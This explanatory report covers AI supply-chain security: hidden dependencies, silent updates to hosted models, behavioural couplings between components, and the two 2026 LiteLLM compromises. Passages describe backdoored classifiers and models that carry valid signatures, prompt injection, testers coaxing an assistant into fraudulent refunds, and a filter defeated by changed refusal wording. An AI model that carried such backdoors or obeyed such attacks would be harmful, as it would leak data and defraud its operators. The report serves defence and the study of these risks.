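# Hidden dependencies and constant updates as obstacles to securing AI systems

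## What an AI system depends on, and what a security check assumes

A dependency of an AI system is anything outside its developer's own code whose content or behaviour affects the system. It can be a model, a software package, a dataset, a tool, an online service, or a company that holds access credentials on the developer's behalf. Most AI products have many dependencies. A firm that puts an assistant on its website usually rents the language model from one company, installs free packages that volunteers or other firms maintain, and connects the assistant to accounts and tools that run elsewhere. Some of these have dependencies of their own, which the developer never chose and which engineers call transitive dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, traced 48 typical open-source projects to 11,508 packages.

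Security teams check AI systems before release and at intervals afterwards. Each check covers the parts in place that day, but many of those parts belong to other people who keep changing them. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), Melina Beykou, a guest author for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that assurance is hard to enforce because whoever deploys the system can't control its hidden dependencies or its continuously changing integrations (live connections to outside tools, services or accounts).

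### A support assistant and its parts

Take an online retailer whose developers build a customer-support assistant. The retailer is invented, but the parts are ordinary ones.

The language model is a hosted model, which means that a provider runs it and the retailer reaches it over a network. The retailer does not hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The retailer's software sends each request to an endpoint, which is a network address together with a model name. The requests pass through a gateway library, an open-source package that formats them for the provider and handles the retailer's access keys. A document index holds the retailer's help pages, cut into passages. An embedding model, run by the same provider, turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that the assistant can find the passages closest to a customer's question.

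Two MCP servers supply the tools. These are programs that offer tools to a language model through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing and calling tools. A courier company runs the server for parcel tracking. The retailer's team runs the other, for orders and small refunds, on its own machines from an open-source package. A content filter checks the model's answers before the customer sees them. It combines rules that the team wrote with a classifier, a small model that the team downloaded from a public repository. The last component is an account connection. An outside integration service holds an access token (a stored credential) for the retailer's customer records and uses it to read and update them for the assistant.

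The table assumes a careful team that pins every dependency it can. Pinning means fixing a dependency to a specific version, or to the exact content of a file, so that it changes only when the team decides to change it.

| Dependency | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer fix its version? | Does the developer learn of a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Its name and its answers only | In part: a dated model name, if the provider offers one | If the provider announces it |
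| Gateway library | Yes, down to the source code | Yes | Yes: it changes when the team upgrades |
| Packages the gateway library brings in | Yes, with tools that list them | Yes | Yes, if someone reads the list at each upgrade |
| Document index | The passages, yes; the embedding model, no | The passages, yes; the embedding model, in part | For the passages, yes; for the embedding model, if the provider announces it |
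| Courier's MCP server | The tool descriptions only | No | If the team compares descriptions; for the code behind them, no |
| Team's own MCP server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Content filter | The rules, yes; the classifier's file, but not what it learned | Yes | Yes |
| Account connection | The permissions it carries, but not how the service guards the token | No | Rarely |

The team does well with files it keeps its own copy of and badly with anything it calls on another company's machines. It does well with one of the two MCP servers and badly with the other, although both use the same protocol. The courier could even move its server to a different host and keep the name. The census *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found 370 servers that had done this.

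*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what typically sits behind a hosted model's name: the weights, one or more system prompts (standing instructions to the model), a retrieval pipeline, misuse classifiers, inference settings, hardware and serving software. Providers update these layers on their own schedules, often without changing the public name. A silent change is a change of content, destination or behaviour under an unchanged name or version. *Silent Updates* (2026) instead defines its term "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users get without a corresponding public notice. Such a change can be a new safety classifier or routing policy, even when the weights stay the same.

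### Three problems that people often merge

A developer may not know that a dependency exists. Suppose the courier's server passes each customer's message to a second language model, from a different provider, to work out which parcel the customer means. The retailer's records would list only one of the two model providers that receive customer text, and nothing else the retailer holds would reveal the other. Dependencies can also be hidden in software that a company runs itself. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of container images, the packaged environments in which much AI software runs. A team may stack several of these, and no single file then declares everything inside. There is little good data on how often developers are unaware of dependencies. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 78% of respondents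 reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, but the survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, all of whom had come to a workshop on the subject.

A team may know about a component but be unable to inspect it. The team here knows that its filter contains a classifier and can keep the classifier's file unchanged for years, but it cannot tell from reading the file which messages the classifier will let through. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained artifacts. A reader can work out how a symbolic artifact behaves from its contents, but a trained artifact's behaviour depends on learned parameters and cannot be worked out by reading them. If somebody trained the classifier to pass any message that contains a certain odd phrase, its file would look like any other classifier's.

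A developer may also be unable to stop a dependency from changing, even one they can see. The courier's tool descriptions are ordinary text that anyone on the retailer's team can read, but the courier can rewrite them after the team has read them.

Treating these problems as one leads people to choose the wrong remedy. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, would help with the courier's undeclared second model but would not stop the courier from editing its tool descriptions. Pinning keeps the classifier on one version but leaves it just as opaque. Tests give some evidence about an opaque component, but that evidence goes out of date as the component changes.

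### What ordinary software can prove

Software engineers have worked on these problems for decades, and their tools are good ones. Each proves something rather narrow.

Developers download packages from a public server called a package registry, which labels each published file with a package name and a version number, such as 1.4.2. Two developers who ask for the same version of a package should receive the same file, but this depends on the registry's rules. Ristea and Mavroudis recall that when the small package left-pad disappeared from the npm registry in 2016, thousands of builds that relied on it broke.

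A lockfile extends the idea to the whole dependency tree. It records the exact version of every package an application uses, including transitive ones, so that a fresh installation next month installs the same versions as today. For the retailer's gateway library, the lockfile prevents a package four levels down from changing overnight.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If a lockfile stores hashes as well as versions, the installer can refuse any file that does not match, even when the registry serves it under the right name. A match proves that the file is the same as when its hash was recorded, but not that it was safe then.

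A signature shows a file's origin by proving that whoever controls a certain private key approved its bytes. If an attacker gets inside the build system that does the signing, the malicious file carries a valid signature. Cesarano and Monperrus count the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway library, as an example.

A reproducible build closes part of that gap. If the same source code, built in the same environment, always yields a bit-for-bit identical file, an outsider can rebuild the package and compare hashes, and a mismatch exposes tampering between source and package.

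This last defence does not work for trained models. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, small variations arise from the order in which graphics processors schedule their work and from rounding in floating-point arithmetic. These compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. They imagine an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a hidden backdoor and a valid chain of signed evidence. An auditor who retrains the model on clean machines gets a different hash, but this would happen even without an attack, so the mismatch does not show whether the model was tampered with.

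Hashes are still useful for downloaded models, but only if someone checks them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined open-source code and found that developers tended to pass a model straight to a loading function without locally checking its identity or integrity, which the study calls "provenance-blind integration".

With a hosted model, there is no file to check. The nearest thing to a pin is a dated model name, which works like a tag in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. A tag should stay put, but its owner can move it, whereas a commit hash is derived from the content and cannot point to anything else. A dated model name likewise holds only as long as the provider keeps to it, and the customer cannot check. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, says a hosted version usually lasts twelve to eighteen months from general release,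 while a pinned library should work the same way years later. An old library still carries security risks, because people keep finding holes in old code and a pinned copy does not receive the repairs. But the retailer can choose when to replace it, and has no such choice when the provider retires a model.

### The system in use and the system examined

In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. A safety evaluation runs a model through prepared tasks or prompts and scores the answers, for instance by how often it refuses harmful requests. An approval is a decision based on such results. All three rely on the usually unwritten assumption that the system in use is the one that was examined.

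The people who set testing rules know that results go out of date. An IBM blog post quotes NIST, the American standards institute, as saying that a penetration test gives the results of particular assessors "at a specific point in time". The British government's guidance on *penetration testing* tells teams to test frequently as they build and to cover the whole system, not just the software. *Penetration testing*, a standard from the UK Health Security Agency, more specifically calls for tests before the first release, at least once a year, and after any significant architectural change, though a team can follow that last rule only if it hears about the change.

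Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the assumption. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a model name, and let *r* be the resolution, which maps the identifier to the configuration that answers, or to nothing (⊥) if the identifier no longer works. The result can depend on a context *c*, which includes the time, the user's region, the type of account and the machine that takes the request. The identifier is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A security claim about *i* is "bound" over *C* if the identifier is stable there and resolves to a configuration, and "unbound" otherwise.

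The statement "this assistant resists refund fraud" means both that some configuration resisted fraud in a test and that customers who use the assistant today reach that same configuration. If the assistant's name is not tied to a fixed configuration, the statement can still be true of the system the testers saw, but the name alone cannot establish that it applies to the system now running. Keeping the configuration fixed does not make it secure, since a name can refer to the same insecure system for years.

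The retailer's case shows how the assumption fails. In March, the retailer pays for a penetration test. The testers pose as customers and try to talk the assistant into refunding other people's orders. The model declines, nearly always with the same short apology. The team has built a filter rule that detects this apology, ends the conversation and hands the case to an employee, so an attacker gets one try before a person looks. The testers find nothing serious, and the retailer approves the assistant for a year.

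In June the provider updates the model so that when it refuses a request, it explains what it cannot do and suggests something else. The refusals no longer contain an apology, so the rule never fires and an attacker can rephrase the request forty times in one sitting. The new model may well refuse each request more reliably than the old one did, but the testers had measured the model and the rule working together.

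The retailer changed nothing. The lockfile and the endpoint's name are the same, and every hash matches. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the general situation, in which operators tune prompts to a model's habits, calibrate thresholds on its outputs and set filters around its refusals, and the provider then replaces the model. The filter's unstated reliance on how the model words a refusal is a behavioural coupling, which lockfiles don't record. The document index has one too, since its stored numbers are meaningful only to the embedding model that produced them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues more broadly that AI supply chains are often non-modular, so combining components can produce effects that none of them shows alone. These failures are hard to notice because the assistant still gives plausible answers and the monitoring, which typically tracks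 speed and error rates, shows no problem.

Most updates probably change nothing a tester would care about, and the formal definition allows for this because a name fails only when it leads to *materially* different configurations. But the retailer cannot tell which updates are harmless without testing, and it does not know when to test. On the yearly schedule, it would discover the dead filter rule the following March, nine months late. Testing after every announced model change takes more work than it sounds. *AI Assurance* notes that a single customer question may pass through separate model calls to check safety, classify the request, rewrite the query, write the answer and format it, and each call needs validating again.

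### From technical debt to security

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers described the work of keeping machine-learning systems running. "Technical debt" is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that results later from developing software quickly. They argued that machine learning adds its own debts, which are hard to spot because they arise between components rather than in any one piece of code. They summed up the cause as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

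Two of their patterns fit the retailer's case closely. An unstable data dependency is an input from another system that changes over time, sometimes because a different team owns it. Sculley and colleagues warned that even improvements to such an input can do harm. If the input has been slightly wrong for months, the model that uses it has learned to compensate, and an unannounced correction makes the model less accurate. An undeclared consumer is the system at the receiving end of such a dependency when it uses a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. The retailer's filter rule is an undeclared consumer of the provider's refusal style, and the provider had no reason to suspect that anyone relied on the apology in its refusals.

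The usual remedy for an unstable input in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is a frozen, versioned copy, which a team keeps using until it has vetted the update. The paper notes that the copy can go stale and that the team has to maintain several versions. Customers of a hosted model can seldom use this remedy because they don't have the weights to copy.

Sculley and colleagues worried mainly about maintenance and said little about attackers, but later authors have applied their idea to security. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies, sorted the debts described there into 31 types and linked these to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. They describe undeclared consumers as a risk to the trustworthiness of the whole system. Their review covers what researchers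 have written, so it does not show how often such debts lead to break-ins. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the 2015 patterns still apply to systems built on language models, but notes that the list predates retrieval pipelines, the serving of large models, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the premise that security teams already defend systems they did not write, cannot fully inspect and cannot reproduce end to end, and that this will not change. He asks teams to write down the assumptions behind a security decision, name who answers for them, and withdraw them when the system changes, which is a more modest goal than full understanding. In the retailer's case, the March approval would have included a note that the filter depends on the wording of the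 model's refusals, and the name of the person responsible for withdrawing that note after a model update. That person would still have needed a way to find out in June that the model had been updated.

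## A measured stack of 48 open-source AI projects

A retailer that installs one gateway library also installs everything that library depends on, and the companies that supply its rented model and tools run large collections of software too. Cesarano and Monperrus designed a hypothetical AI system, from data collection and training to the answers users see, and counted the software it would need.

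They began with a list of jobs, such as scheduling training runs, storing vectors or keeping a registry of models, and prompted a language model to propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production, and they made sure every job had at least one project. They pinned each of the remaining 48 projects to a specific release.

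The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. Their manifests, the files that declare which packages a project needs, list 4,664 packages. The researchers used the standard package managers to find what those packages need in turn, and so on down the chain. This produced 11,508 packages with another 309 million lines, nearly four for every line in the projects themselves, which brings the total to about 392 million.

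### What the count can show

The count doesn't show how many of those packages have a security flaw, and much of their code will never run in any given product. It also overstates the number of packages in most products. The 48 projects include software for collecting data and training models, and the retailer does neither. Its model provider presumably does both, so the retailer may well depend on software like this, but it cannot count the packages on the provider's machines.

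In other respects the count is too small. For projects written in C and C++, it includes only direct dependencies. It also leaves out trained models, datasets, and anything a program loads only when it runs, such as drivers for graphics processors.

The line count is more useful for showing what kind of code an AI system depends on. About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects belong to a shared layer of container, monitoring and deployment tools, and hardly any of that code is specific to AI. An attacker who gets into that layer can reach data pipelines, training and serving at once. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the LiteLLM compromise as an example.

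In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) counted in the other direction, from packages to the software that uses them. They collected 13,486 packages related to language models from the main Python and JavaScript registries and drew 2,571 trees, each starting from a package that others build on. At least half of the trees contain no more than two packages, while the largest contains 5,205. More than 1,300 packages depend directly or indirectly on transformers, a popular library for loading and running models. A flaw in transformers could affect any of them, although a given package may never call the faulty code.

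Hu and colleagues matched 180 known vulnerabilities to their collection, about one for every 75 packages. The true number is surely higher, since this counts only reported flaws. Their dependency trees also leave out general-purpose packages, which make up most of the shared layer that dominates the other count. Even so, the lopsided trees suggest that a long list of packages is a poor guide to risk unless it also shows which packages many others rely on.

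### Four missing properties

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability, four properties that engineers can often get from ordinary software.

A file is verifiable if anyone who receives it can confirm, without trusting its producer, that it is what the producer claims. A hash is not enough to verify a model, because it identifies the file exactly but does not show how the model was trained. A model trained on data that an attacker has altered also has a valid hash. An outsider cannot check the hash by retraining the model, because retraining yields different weights and therefore a different hash.

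Frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto add signed statements about how a file was produced. Cesarano and Monperrus object that the buyer must then trust the signer. A buyer can check some steps without that trust. Quantization, for example, stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. They treat it as deterministic, so a buyer with the original weights could repeat it and compare hashes. They propose checking every such step this way, which would leave only training dependent on signed evidence.

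Versioning means that an operator can pin all the parts of a system to versions that work together and return to those versions later. This requires a record of which parts depend on each other's behaviour, which AI systems rarely have. Observability means that the operator can see a change in behaviour in the monitoring data and trace it to the part that changed.

Traceability means being able to list everything that went into an artifact and everything that others later made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images paired with text. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody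 could look up which ones they were.

### Couplings that no package manager records

A package manager can enforce a rule such as "library A needs version 2 or later of library B" because A's developers declared it in a machine-readable manifest. Cesarano and Monperrus describe three behavioural couplings that no manifest records.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fits a model to a particular task. In a common method called LoRA, the developer freezes the base model and trains only the extra weights. If *W* is one of the base model's weight matrices and Δ*W* is the learned adjustment, the finished system computes with *W* + Δ*W*. The developer trained Δ*W* to work with that particular *W*. If the publisher then releases a revised base model in which a matrix *W*′ of the same size replaces *W*, the adapter may still load, but the system now computes with *W*′ + Δ*W*, a combination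 that nobody trained or tested. It might work well enough, or it might lose the behavior the adapter was meant to add, such as declining certain requests.

A search index similarly depends on its embedding model, because the distance between one model's vector for a question and another model's vector for a passage means little. If the vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the search will normally stop with an error. If the number is the same, the search still returns the nearest passages, but they are not necessarily the most relevant.

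The size of the damage is uncertain. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) used a newer model's queries to search indexes of a million texts built with an older model. Recall was 59% to 72% of what a rebuilt index would give, or 21% when the older model had a much simpler design. A learned translation between the models' vectors raised the 59–72% range to 95–99%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, found translation far less effective. In one typical upgrade, the old model placed 83% of the relevant passages in its top ten results and the new model placed 88%. The best of five translation methods placed only about 56%, or 64% of the new model's figure, so keeping the old model would have been better. Vejendla measured agreement with the new model's own results, whereas Zhao and colleagues used relevance judgments, but this does not obviously explain such a large difference.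 Oddly, Vejendla's searches without any translation also did about as well, relative to the new model, as the best translated searches in the other paper. Vejendla's figures are probably too optimistic to plan with. Zhao and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to retire the old index must eventually re-encode every document, whichever method keeps the search working in the meantime.

The third coupling is between a prompt and the format of the model's output. Suppose the retailer's software asks the model to label each customer message "refund", "tracking" or "other", and compares the reply with those words. If an updated model answers "Refund request", the reply matches none of them, so the software files the message under "other" and the customer waits in the wrong queue.

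Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected cases of mismatched components from developers' discussions on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. (Their paper, *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, shares its main title with the Plexal and Oxford survey.) In one case, a broken tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads, and inconsistent prompt formatting together made a model drift out of its assigned role. In another, a Mistral model kept producing empty output until the service crashed. Publishers usually ship a model and its tokenizer together because the two must match, which shows that coupled components are easier to manage when the same party supplies both.

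Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent of the lockfile for the whole assembly. It would record which adapter belongs to which base model, which index to which embedding model, and which prompt to which output format, so that software could reject a mismatch. This could work for parts the operator stores. With a hosted model, the operator can restore its own earlier prompts and filters but not the provider's earlier weights, so it would need a contract requiring the provider to keep the old version available.

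### Three changes in two weeks

When two ordinary packages are incompatible, the program usually fails to compile or stops with an error message that points to the fault. Cesarano and Monperrus call this failing loudly. AI systems often fail silently, in that they keep running and return plausible but worse answers.

Their example is a document-search system in which a model answers questions from retrieved passages. Its answers have got worse. Within the same two weeks, the operators re-indexed the documents after an update to the embedding model, tightened a guardrail (a filter on the model's output), and edited the system prompt. The dashboards still show normal latency and error rates.

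Any of the changes could have caused the problem. The new index may return less relevant passages, the guardrail may block good answers, or the edited prompt may make the model too cautious. With an old and a new version of each part, the team has eight combinations to test. Testing one change at a time could miss the cause, because the changes may interact. For example, an instruction to answer only from the retrieved passages does little harm until the passages get worse. The team also needs the old versions. An old prompt is easy to keep, but an old index is useful only with the old embedding model, which a provider may have withdrawn.

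All this assumes the team has noticed the decline. Without a record of normal answers, it may learn of the problem only when enough users complain, and by then other parts may have changed too. The dashboards could look just as normal if an attacker had quietly weakened the guardrail.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging every response with the identifiers of the model, prompt, index, guardrail and settings that produced it. The operator would also watch for shifts in measures such as refusal rates and answer lengths, and compare their dates with the log of changes. If the index changed on Monday and the guardrail on Thursday, the answers from Tuesday and Wednesday would show the effect of the new index alone. According to the paper, mainstream serving software offered neither the tagging nor the monitoring in 2026. The tags also would not reveal a change that a provider made without renaming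 the model.

### Links between suppliers

A developer usually knows its direct suppliers but not how they are connected to one another. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents these connections as a directed graph. Each model or dataset is a node, and an arrow runs from *a* to *b* if somebody used *a* to make *b*. A model's ancestors are all the nodes with a path of arrows leading to it. If the model's developer can see only *m* steps back, any link between ancestors beyond that range is a hidden interaction.

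In one example, a company fine-tunes a base model on a new dataset. The company knows where it got both, but it doesn't know that the dataset's supplier drew partly on the base model's training data, so it treats the two sources as independent. The fine-tuned model may be overconfident about the shared material, and the company has no reason to check for this.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, is a stranger example. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and then train a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too, although its training data never mention them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. A company that buys training data from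 one supplier and a base model from another would therefore want to know whether the data seller had used a relative of that base model, but it cannot find out by reading the data. Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the LoRA method, while other researchers have seen traits pass between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

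Getting suppliers to share information helps only if the information survives the journey. Hopkins and colleagues studied a hiring tool whose developer must explain each decision but cannot cheaply probe the models it bought from others. It has to combine its suppliers' explanations with its own. Each explanation is a linear estimate of how a small change in the input would change the output, and each contains some error. If *e*₁ is the expected squared error in the final explanation, *e*_d is the error at the far end of a chain of *d* models, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ are constants, then in the limit of very small input changes

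*e*₁ ≤ *C*₃^(*d*−1) · *e*_d + *C*₄ · (1 + *C*₃ + … + *C*₃^(*d*−2)).

When *C*₃ is greater than 1, this bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the combined explanations moved further from the direct ones as the chains became longer and wider. The result applies to information that each supplier has to estimate, not to component lists, which suppliers can pass on without approximation.

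Hopkins and colleagues also define dispersed control, which exists when a supplier can make a change whose effects the developer cannot undo by adjusting its own component. A developer in that position could see the whole graph and still be unable to restore the system's earlier behaviour.

### How much of this is new

Most of what Cesarano and Monperrus counted poses the same security problems as ordinary software, so their claim that the mechanisms that protect ordinary software "do not transfer to AI systems" is too strong for those parts. The 11,508 packages are ordinary software, and lockfiles, hashes and signatures work on them as they do elsewhere. Container images with undeclared contents and build systems that hold too many credentials are also familiar problems outside AI. Companies that rent map data or payment processing also rely on remote services that change behind a fixed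 address, and often cannot pin them to one version.

The contrast between loud and silent failure is a matter of degree. A library update that changes how prices are rounded may raise no error, but a developer can catch the change with a test that expects 19.99. Such a test is harder to write for answers to customers' questions, which rarely have one correct wording. The paper also says that software lineage is simple because each product has a single parent, which is hard to reconcile with programs that combine dozens of libraries. The difference is that a build file lists those libraries, while a model made by averaging the weights of several others contains no list of them in its weights.

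Trained models add three obstacles: nobody can check them by rebuilding them, nobody can work out their behaviour by reading them, and they come to rely on one another in ways no developer wrote down. This entanglement predates language models, and Sculley and colleagues described it in 2015.

Developers mostly discuss the older problems. Nguyen, Le and Babar analysed by hand a sample of 753 posts from the 312,868 that a classifier had marked as security-related, and counted each mention of an issue or a solution.

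| Where the problem or solution lies | Mentions of issues | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The first two rows account for about 84% of the issues. This partly reflects a broad definition of security, under which crashes from incompatible files or frameworks make up the largest group. Discussion boards are also a poor source for silent failures, because people report what they notice. The scarcity of solutions for models and data is more informative than the issue counts. Developers who recognised a problem with either often worked around it, for instance by rewording prompts, without changing the model.

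Developers had more suggestions for ordinary package problems, such as upgrading a vulnerable package or checking its hash before installation. These problems also do damage in AI projects. Nguyen, Le and Babar recount an attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, in which attackers exploited a flaw to publish versions that secretly installed cryptocurrency miners. Developers of other projects that used the package, including the image-generation tool ComfyUI, raised the alarm after detecting mining in their own applications.

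## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway library like the one in the retailer's assistant. The attackers who published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026 wanted credentials, whereas those who tampered with Ultralytics wanted other people's computing power. In March the attackers uploaded the files themselves with a stolen publishing credential. In October they took over LiteLLM's release pipeline, which built, signed and published the malware.

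### Why a gateway holds so many keys

Model providers expect requests in different formats. LiteLLM lets developers write every request in OpenAI's format and translates it for whichever provider they choose. By its own description, LiteLLM covers more than a hundred models and can retry a failed request or send it elsewhere. Developers can use it as a library inside one program or run it as a proxy, a server that passes on requests from all of a company's applications.

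LiteLLM needs an API key for each model provider, a secret string that identifies which account to bill. A LiteLLM proxy can store these keys in a database, so a thief who copies the database can use every model account the company has connected. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for criminals running models at a victim's expense. The machine running the proxy often holds cloud logins and database passwords as well.

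Some operators secure their LiteLLM gateways badly. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. Nearly one in ten either required no password or accepted a default master key, the password that controls the whole gateway. The software itself also had a bug that could copy users' API keys into its logs in plain text, according to an incident report dated 18 March (LiteLLM, 2026).

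### March: a stolen publishing credential

The March attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. Many projects run Trivy automatically through a ready-made step called a GitHub Action. On 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers changed version tags in that action's repository to point to a malicious release. Projects that used those tags received code that collected credentials.

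LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated steps that test, scan and publish each new version, ran the scanner Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes two further weaknesses. All the steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing to PyPI, the main Python package registry, were stored there permanently as environment variables, which any program running in that environment can read. Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials, although it didn't need them.

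The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the security firm Endor Labs found malicious code in the packages that was not in the project's GitHub source. The code gathered passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address LiteLLM did not own. Endor Labs attributed the attack to the group TeamPCP, which had been targeting security tools because they tend to run close to valuable credentials.

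According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM also allowed for a longer exposure when it told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check their systems.

Anyone who installed LiteLLM during the exposure without specifying a version could get the malware. This included people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks, MCP servers and other tools install it as a transitive dependency. People who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or who installed from the source on GitHub, were safe. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which comes with the proxy installed, was also clean because LiteLLM had pinned the packages in it.

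### Code that runs whenever Python starts

Most products never run much of the code they install, but this gave little protection against either attack. Python keeps installed packages in a folder called site-packages. Each time it starts, it looks there for files ending in .pth, which list other places to look for code, and it executes some of the lines in them. It then tries to load a module called sitecustomize, which administrators use for local settings. Malware in either place runs before the user's program, even if that program doesn't use the package that brought the malware.

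In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in LiteLLM's proxy module, so it ran only when a program loaded that module. In version 1.82.8, they added a .pth file that ran the code every time Python started. But they mistakenly created a loop in which each new Python process triggered the .pth file again and started another. According to Snyk, a developer's machine ran out of memory shortly after he installed the package, and he traced the problem to the file. He published his findings, and the news spread within the hour. The attackers then used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

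The October malware used both kinds of startup file. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft analysis (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), describes how the malware stole credentials through these files and included a component for loading more code from outside. Clean-up was harder because pip, the usual tool for checking which version of a package is installed, is a Python program, so running it set off the malware again. LiteLLM advised users to delete the files from the command line before starting Python.

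### October: the official pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. The German trade magazine IT-Administrator, in *LiteLLM* (2026), lists the new safeguards. Releases went through a private repository and PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which accepts uploads only from a named build process, so a stolen PyPI password would no longer have been enough to publish a release. LiteLLM also signed its Docker images and limited publishing to one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office.

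The October attacker started with a different key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that somebody at LiteLLM put in a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of the company's experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key.

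According to the analysis quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the attacker used the master key to get into the agent platform on 10 October and took a GitHub access token that the platform used. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that owner's rights. The attacker used it to run build jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two other engineers.

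Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop to ship bug fixes daily. A release now needed only one engineer to trigger it and another to approve it, and the attacker had three engineers' tokens. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection against unreviewed changes and alter the release process. The attacker then triggered the release from one account, approved it from a second, and used the third to delete the records of the run, which left investigators with fewer logs.

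The altered process took its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. The real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. LiteLLM's pipeline then built version 1.107.0 from the lookalike, signed it and published it, while the official source for that version stayed clean.

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious image was on Docker Hub, the main public registry for Docker images, from 11:46 to 14:20, and on GitHub's registry until 13:51. On these registries, the malware reached people who had not asked for version 1.107.0. A Docker tag is a name that points to an image, and some tags are meant to move to newer images. LiteLLM's tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the malicious image during those hours, so even a server that downloaded "main-stable" at noon received malware. LiteLLM had made its version tags unchangeable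 after March, but general-purpose tags are only useful if they move. Users can avoid them by requesting an image by its digest, a hash of its contents.

This meant that the official Docker image, one of the safe choices in March, could infect users in October. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

### Counting the victims

The cloud security company Wiz put downloads of the October package at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Wiz also saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within hours to find out which AI models the accounts could access.

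The download count is a rough guide to the number of victims. One build server may download a package many times in an afternoon, and security firms fetch copies to study, but the count also leaves out everyone who got the malware through Docker. Still, the count does suggest that most users had some protection. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged to rotate credentials* puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in the time the bad package was available. If that day was typical, about four in five downloads were of other versions, presumably in many cases because someone had pinned them.

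Estimates for March are harder to interpret. The security company SOCRadar reasoned that 40 minutes at 3.4 million downloads a day meant hundreds of thousands of automated installations. That rate gives about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes, and many of those would have been of older, pinned versions.

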